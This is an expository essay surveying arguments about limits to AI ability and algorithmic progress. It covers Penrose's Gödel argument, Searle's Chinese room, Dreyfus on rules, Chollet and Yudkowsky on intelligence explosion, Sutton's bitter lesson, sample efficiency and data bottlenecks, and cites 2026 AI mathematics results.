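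In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose argued that people could check the formal system F piece by piece, since they would recognize each axiom as true and each rule as valid. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain or a neural network does not divide into axioms and rules of that kind. Logicians can construct an equivalent set of rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the whole network.

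Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced such an algorithm, because advanced mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favored a general capacity for understanding instead. But his critics can reply that it favored a general capacity for learning, which could be computational. Penrose also argues that people could know the procedure that built the algorithm, even if the finished algorithm were too complicated to grasp. Developers of language models do have the training code, but it does not show whether everything the trained model asserts will be true.

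His newer argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F, starts by supposing that F contains every method of proof open to human mathematicians, or "I am F" for short. Mathematicians trust their methods, so F must be sound. The larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just established it using only the methods of F and the assumption "I am F", which are all that F′ contains. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that the mathematician is not F.

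Chalmers considers this argument much stronger, but thinks the error is in the step where mathematicians claim to know that they are sound. Using a construction suggested by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. Suppose a reasoner is certain that it is sound and considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If it believed the sentence, the sentence would be false and the reasoner would be unsound. Since it is certain that it is sound, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that conclusion is what the sentence states, so the reasoner now believes the sentence and is unsound. The reasoner need not be a computer, so Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the certainty about soundness and not to the assumption "I am F".

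Penrose answers by restricting the reasoner to claims about P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" is not a P-sentence if the reasoner is not a computer, so the contradiction does not arise. Penrose's example is an imaginary oracle that asserts a P-sentence exactly when that sentence is true. Such an oracle can trust itself without contradiction.

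Even with the restriction, a reasoner that is a computer cannot prove its own soundness, because of Gödel's second theorem. Either mathematicians are not computers, or they cannot be certain that their methods are sound. Penrose rejects the second possibility because he thinks science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But mathematicians can give up certainty without accepting that their methods are unsound, and they can still have excellent reasons to trust them. They would therefore lose little by accepting the second possibility, and the argument does not rule it out.

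### The predictions and the mathematics of 2026

Even if Lucas were right, the limit he described would hardly show up in AI research. Each system would be unable to prove certain sentences about itself, but benchmarks do not test these, and the compute needed for everything else could keep falling.

Penrose predicts a much lower ceiling for computational AI. He denies that it could produce a robot that understands mathematics, or one that converses as fluently as the robot mathematician in his book. He expects that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding. Language models now converse fluently, and their recent mathematical results directly test his claim that computational AI cannot understand mathematics.

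The most famous of these results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Euronews covered in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof on November 20, having found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof-checking programs.

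The proof does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Lean accepts only steps that follow from its fixed rules, so the Riemann hypothesis is not one of the truths that those rules cannot prove. But the hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, because a computer searching for counterexamples would eventually find one if any existed. Penrose's argument is about how people recognize the truth of such sentences, and a computer helped to establish one that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

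Penrose could answer that Alpöge supplied the understanding. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he directed the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key idea toward the end of the argument. This answer is less convincing for OpenAI's new Fourier transform algorithms, which AI generated. If there is a ceiling on mathematical performance, it is higher than Penrose expected.

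One of Penrose's points concerns efficiency. A critic had suggested that a computer could use a finite list of stored answers to imitate any person. Penrose replied that such a list would be "hopelessly inefficient", because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially. If each turn of a conversation could go ten ways, 20 turns would require about 10²⁰ stored answers. This is a good objection to stored answers but not to algorithms in general, since a language model calculates each answer when someone asks for it.

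### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's argument allows that a program might perform perfectly. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail.

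Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to return for the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers. His answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

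Critics say that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. A critic can insist that a second system inside the man understands it, but Searle replies that this system knows only which squiggles follow which. Better answers from the room could not settle the dispute, because both sides already assume the answers are perfect.

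Searle argues against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. Chalmers separates three questions that such debates tend to mix up: what it takes to simulate a person's physical action, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Only the first is about what a program can do, and Searle's argument does not depend on it.

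Searle's Chinese room argument has no consequences for algorithmic efficiency. If a new rulebook gave the same answers in half as many steps, the man in the room would finish in half the time and understand no more Chinese than before. Searle's conclusion would be the same whether the compute needed for a given benchmark score fell tenfold a year or stopped falling.

The Riemann proof is a real example of correctness without understanding. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Searle could accept that every line is valid and still deny that Claude understood any of it.

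### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human skill does not consist of following rules. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a university outline of his critique, traces the opposing view to Socrates, who thought understanding piety meant knowing the rules that separate pious acts from impious ones. Nobody in the dialogues could state those rules, so Plato concluded that people know them unconsciously. Dreyfus thought early AI researchers had inherited this assumption.

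Dreyfus also raised the problem of relevance. A programmer might give a self-driving car the rule "slow down in the rain". The car then needs another rule for when rain matters, since a few drops on a warm road do not, and more rules for exceptions, such as when an ambulance is behind it. Each new rule raises the question of when it applies, whereas an experienced driver simply notices what is important.

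The early forecasts that Dreyfus attacked did fail. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching through huge numbers of positions with rules that people had written. It had none of the intuition that Dreyfus considered essential to expert play, but it could still win by using more computation.

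The argument about rules largely doesn't apply to systems that learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, contrasted two visions of the computer that had competed since the 1950s. In one, researchers program a mind by giving the computer symbols and rules, and in the other they model the brain, which led to neural networks. A trained network does follow the rules of arithmetic, but none of those rules is about rain or piety. It learns what matters from examples, so nobody has to write it down. Dreyfus also thought that skill requires a body and a human way of life, but that argument is about surroundings and is separate from the one about rules.

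In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) proposed that AI should follow the philosopher Martin Heidegger more closely, so he did not treat the problem as hopeless. His argument is therefore best read as a prediction that one family of methods would stall. Algorithmic progress could continue only if researchers switched to another family, as they did when they turned from written rules to neural networks. A forecaster who had extrapolated progress in rule-based programs would have missed that change.

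### Jaeger and colleagues on relevance

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument about relevance to all algorithms, including those that learn. It contrasts the "small world" of an algorithm, in which every problem is well defined, with the "large world" of an organism, which contains an indefinite number of things that might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to decide what the problem is and which features of its surroundings are relevant to it.

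They argue that no algorithm can do this in general. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and relevant things share no property that identifies them. An algorithm could search for the right way to frame a problem, but that search is itself a problem that needs a frame, and so on without end. In their view, organisms avoid this regress because they have their own goals, which come from having to keep themselves alive. A bacterium that meets a nutrient and a toxin together has its survival at stake. They think an algorithm works within a frame that a programmer supplied, even in unsupervised learning, where a system finds patterns in unlabeled data.

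Chalmers's point about neural networks suggests a reply. The regress arises only if the system has to choose each frame by an explicit search. A network can respond to what matters without one, because training has already shaped its responses. Jaeger and colleagues give a similar account of bacteria, in which natural selection has built in reactions that worked for earlier generations. They could answer that developers still choose the training goal and the form of the data. But choosing the form of the data doesn't necessarily determine the problems in advance, since ordinary text can describe situations that no developer thought of.

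Their argument sets no clear ceiling on performance, because they accept that algorithms can "superficially mimic or emulate" the process and do not say how good the imitation can get. The argument also sets no minimum on the compute needed to solve a problem that someone has already defined. It could matter more for the feedback loop in AI research. If people always had to decide which problems were worth solving, research would eventually have to wait for them, however efficient the algorithms became.

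The Riemann hypothesis is a weak test of this claim, because mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long before the proof. Finding the proof still required judgment about which ideas were relevant, and according to Alpöge, Claude supplied some of that judgment.

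## Arguments that ability depends on data, experience and surroundings

More moderate critics accept that a computer could do whatever a mind does, but argue that a better algorithm is not enough, because ability also depends on what a system has learned from, which tools it has and what it can try out in the world. If so, algorithms could keep improving exponentially while the abilities of AI systems rose much more slowly.

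### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the machine learning library Keras, made this case in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who writes about the risks of self-improving AI, answered it passage by passage in "A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion" (2017).

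Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance on average across all possible problems, and doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. He also thinks people get most of their ability from tools and culture. As evidence, he says that children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language, and that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything equally exceptional. He concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". If so, improving only an AI's algorithm would do little to increase its ability, because its environment would still limit it.

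The theorem is weak support because nearly all possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many patterns. A method that can find more kinds of pattern is more general in any world that contains them. Yudkowsky's example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. It learns any fixed bias but cannot detect that heads and tails strictly alternate, which a person soon notices.

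Yudkowsky answers the argument from culture with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. The example shows that culture is sometimes unnecessary. But Go has fixed rules and practicing it takes few resources, so the example is weaker evidence that science can do without culture.

Chollet doesn't deny that AI can speed up research, but he says in an interview (AI Podcast's *François Chollet*) that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a newer version of the argument, in which adding more AI agents to a problem brings more friction and repeated work.

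His main evidence is that science advances linearly even though the effort going into it keeps growing. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics advances little faster than it did in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, thinks science has been accelerating, because discoveries improve the tools used to make further discoveries. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which physicists now use to run simulations.

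Counting discoveries can't settle whether progress is exponential or linear, because there is no agreed unit for a discovery's importance. Even chip progress, which can be measured by transistor density, fits both descriptions. Density grew exponentially, but progress was linear if each doubling counts as one step, and sustaining it took ever more researchers.

Some of Chollet's examples are now out of date. In 2017 he could describe AI systems as specialists in narrow tasks such as Go or image labeling, but a single language model now writes code, answers medical questions and proves theorems. His remark about mathematics looks even weaker. The independently verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. In the same week, according to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity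 theory five hours apart. Two results don't establish a new rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a century of even progress.

AI systems have also done well on ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of tests, which consist of puzzles unlike any the system has seen. Chollet wrote in January 2025, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is weak evidence of how close a system is to a person. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24 percent to 91 percent in a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the third version, though only with a special test setup. Its reliance on that setup fits Chollet's view that ability lies partly in the tools around a mind, as does the fact that language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote.

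### Which algorithms the bitter lesson favors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attributes most progress in AI to computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built what people knew about the subject into their systems, which helped only for a while. Eventually a more general method that used far more computation overtook their work. Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, of which Moore's law is the best-known part.

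Search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, are themselves families of algorithms, and someone had to invent the versions that work, so his lesson doesn't mean that algorithms hardly matter or that developers only need more chips. It is more useful as a rule for choosing among algorithms, which is to prefer those whose advantage grows with compute. The transformer fits this rule, because its measured lead over the LSTM widened in larger training runs. The advantage of built-in knowledge tends to shrink as compute grows. A hand-designed edge detector might make a small vision system 10 times more efficient but not help a large one, because the large one learns better features by itself.

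But human insight can also scale. The fast Fourier transform came from studying the structure of a single problem, and it saves more computation as the problem grows. Sutton also chose his four fields after the outcomes were known, and Grace saw the same weakness in retrospective examples of solver progress.

Sutton writes that if available computation stayed constant, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A software intelligence explosion would happen on fixed hardware, so the history he describes is a poor guide to it.

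Chollet also credits falling computing costs for the breakthroughs of the 2010s, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. But he thinks the focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorized skill and general intelligence. How much of a model's skill is memorized depends on its training data, which Sutton says little about.

### How much data people and models need

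Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (first published in June 2026 as "The sample efficiency black hole"), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

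The gap persists after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Patel infers that most progress comes from more and better data rather than better learning. He sees little sign that training has become more sample-efficient in recent years, and he notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Distillation lets rivals copy data but not training tricks, so he thinks catching up would take longer if tricks mattered most. This evidence is indirect, since DeepSeek and others also publish their methods. He later ran a more direct experiment with Han, which found a 12.0-fold gain from new text and a 3.7-fold gain from new recipes, though it covered only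 small models.

Larger models need less data, so part of the gap could come from the size of the brain, which has perhaps 100 trillion connections. Patel responds using the DeepMind scaling law, in which model size and data contribute separate terms to the loss. When a developer balances the two to save compute, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The data term is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28, so the developer would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to 10. Both figures are far smaller than the 50,000-fold gap.

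Two of Patel's commenters objected to using loss as the measure. One pointed out that people are far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so no amount of reading would bring a person to the same loss. The other noted that a small drop in loss might make a model much faster at learning new tasks.

Another possible explanation is that billions of years of evolution served as pretraining. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good learning method and good goals, but not the equivalent of trained parameters.

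The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair because they set an experienced person against a network that starts from nothing. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent some 16 years learning how objects move. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the disguised version.

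Trained models can also learn quickly. A language model can often use a new notation correctly after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual, in the same session. By this measure, a model needs the enormous amount of data only once. Patel answers that developers still need a great deal of data to add each new skill permanently, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

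The size of the gap depends on whether sight and sound count as data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a 40-trillion-token text collection contains. Patel puts all sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at least a thousand times less. But the amount may not matter much. Patel observes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Gwern makes a similar point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore, but finds their choices unimpressive.

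Developers can also improve sample efficiency by using more computation. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model of its game and repeatedly reanalyzes past play, beat the human baseline in 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of playing time. Because such methods do more calculation per example, an advance in sample efficiency could look like a loss of efficiency when measured in training compute.

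In a comment on the essay, Byrnes says no existing algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, developers of self-driving cars would have used that easier approach.

Poor sample efficiency need not limit sales, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. It matters more for work that keeps presenting unfamiliar problems, as AI research may.

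### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree that human data is running out as a source of progress, at least in mathematics, programming and science. They want AI systems to generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Silver led the development of DeepMind's game-playing systems and has since founded the company Ineffable Intelligence, with about $1 billion in reported initial funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

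Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker matters because it tests whether a proof is valid. They argue that when human experts rate a model's answers instead, the model can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

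AI can gain experience quickly and cheaply in mathematics and games, but not in most other fields. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played about 13,300 years' worth of games in 44 days. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Kyle Cranmer points out that experiments on physical systems take time and money. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad describes letting an AI learn to steer the proton beam at CERN, where one mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

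### Why one input cannot be extrapolated alone

These arguments treat algorithms, compute and data as complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the result however plentiful the others are. A simple production function, which gives output as a function of inputs, shows the effect on a forecast. Let X be effective compute, Z useful data, and Y the ability they produce:

Y = 2XZ/(X + Z)

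Suppose X and Z both start at 1 and effective compute grows threefold a year.

| Year | Ability if data also grows threefold | Ability if data grows 1.5-fold | Ability if data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.0 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 243 | 14.7 | 1.99 |

If data is fixed, ability never exceeds 2, even though effective compute grows exponentially. If data grows slowly, ability eventually grows at the same rate as the data. A forecaster with records only from years when both inputs tripled would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart and could not tell from it that the trend depended on data.

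How badly the forecast fails depends on how easily one input can replace another. If ability were the square root of X times Z, it would still grow 1.73-fold a year with fixed data. The DeepMind scaling law is closer to the formula in the table, because with a fixed amount of text the loss can't fall below a certain level, however large the model is. The dispute over experiment compute suggests that research may work similarly. Yudkowsky, who expects rapid self-improvement, guesses that chips a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up 50-fold.

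Better algorithms may also get more out of each token. If they double the value of both compute and data, Y doubles and no data shortage develops. The records don't show whether algorithms have been making better use of text, because Ho and colleagues' estimates could not separate this from improvements in the text itself.

### Whether data shortages would stop rapid progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) bases its argument on algorithms that save data as well as compute. If software progress means reaching the same ability with less of both, it doesn't require ever more text, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

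Forethought expects shortages of two kinds of data to slow progress. The first is high-quality data. Developers can now improve their data by filtering the web or paying experts, but once AI exceeds the best human work, it will have to construct better examples from scratch. The second is data about new methods. Models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, and a method that an AI has just invented would have no such literature.

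Forethought argues that these handicaps would be about equally large at every stage, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of 36. The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the slowdown factor instead doubled with every advance, from 1.5 to 3 and then 6, each advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap but no measurements, and would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

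Forethought also concedes that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and that forecasts extrapolating from past "algorithmic" gains are too aggressive if many of those gains came from human data that was easy to collect. Like Patel, Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved.

For the rest of the economy, Forethought expects AI researchers to invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. A method developed on digital tasks might transfer to physical ones, just as the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share them, though Forethought thinks competition would overcome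 most of the resistance. AI would still learn slowly wherever results take months or years to appear, as in drug trials, because recordings can't shorten the wait.
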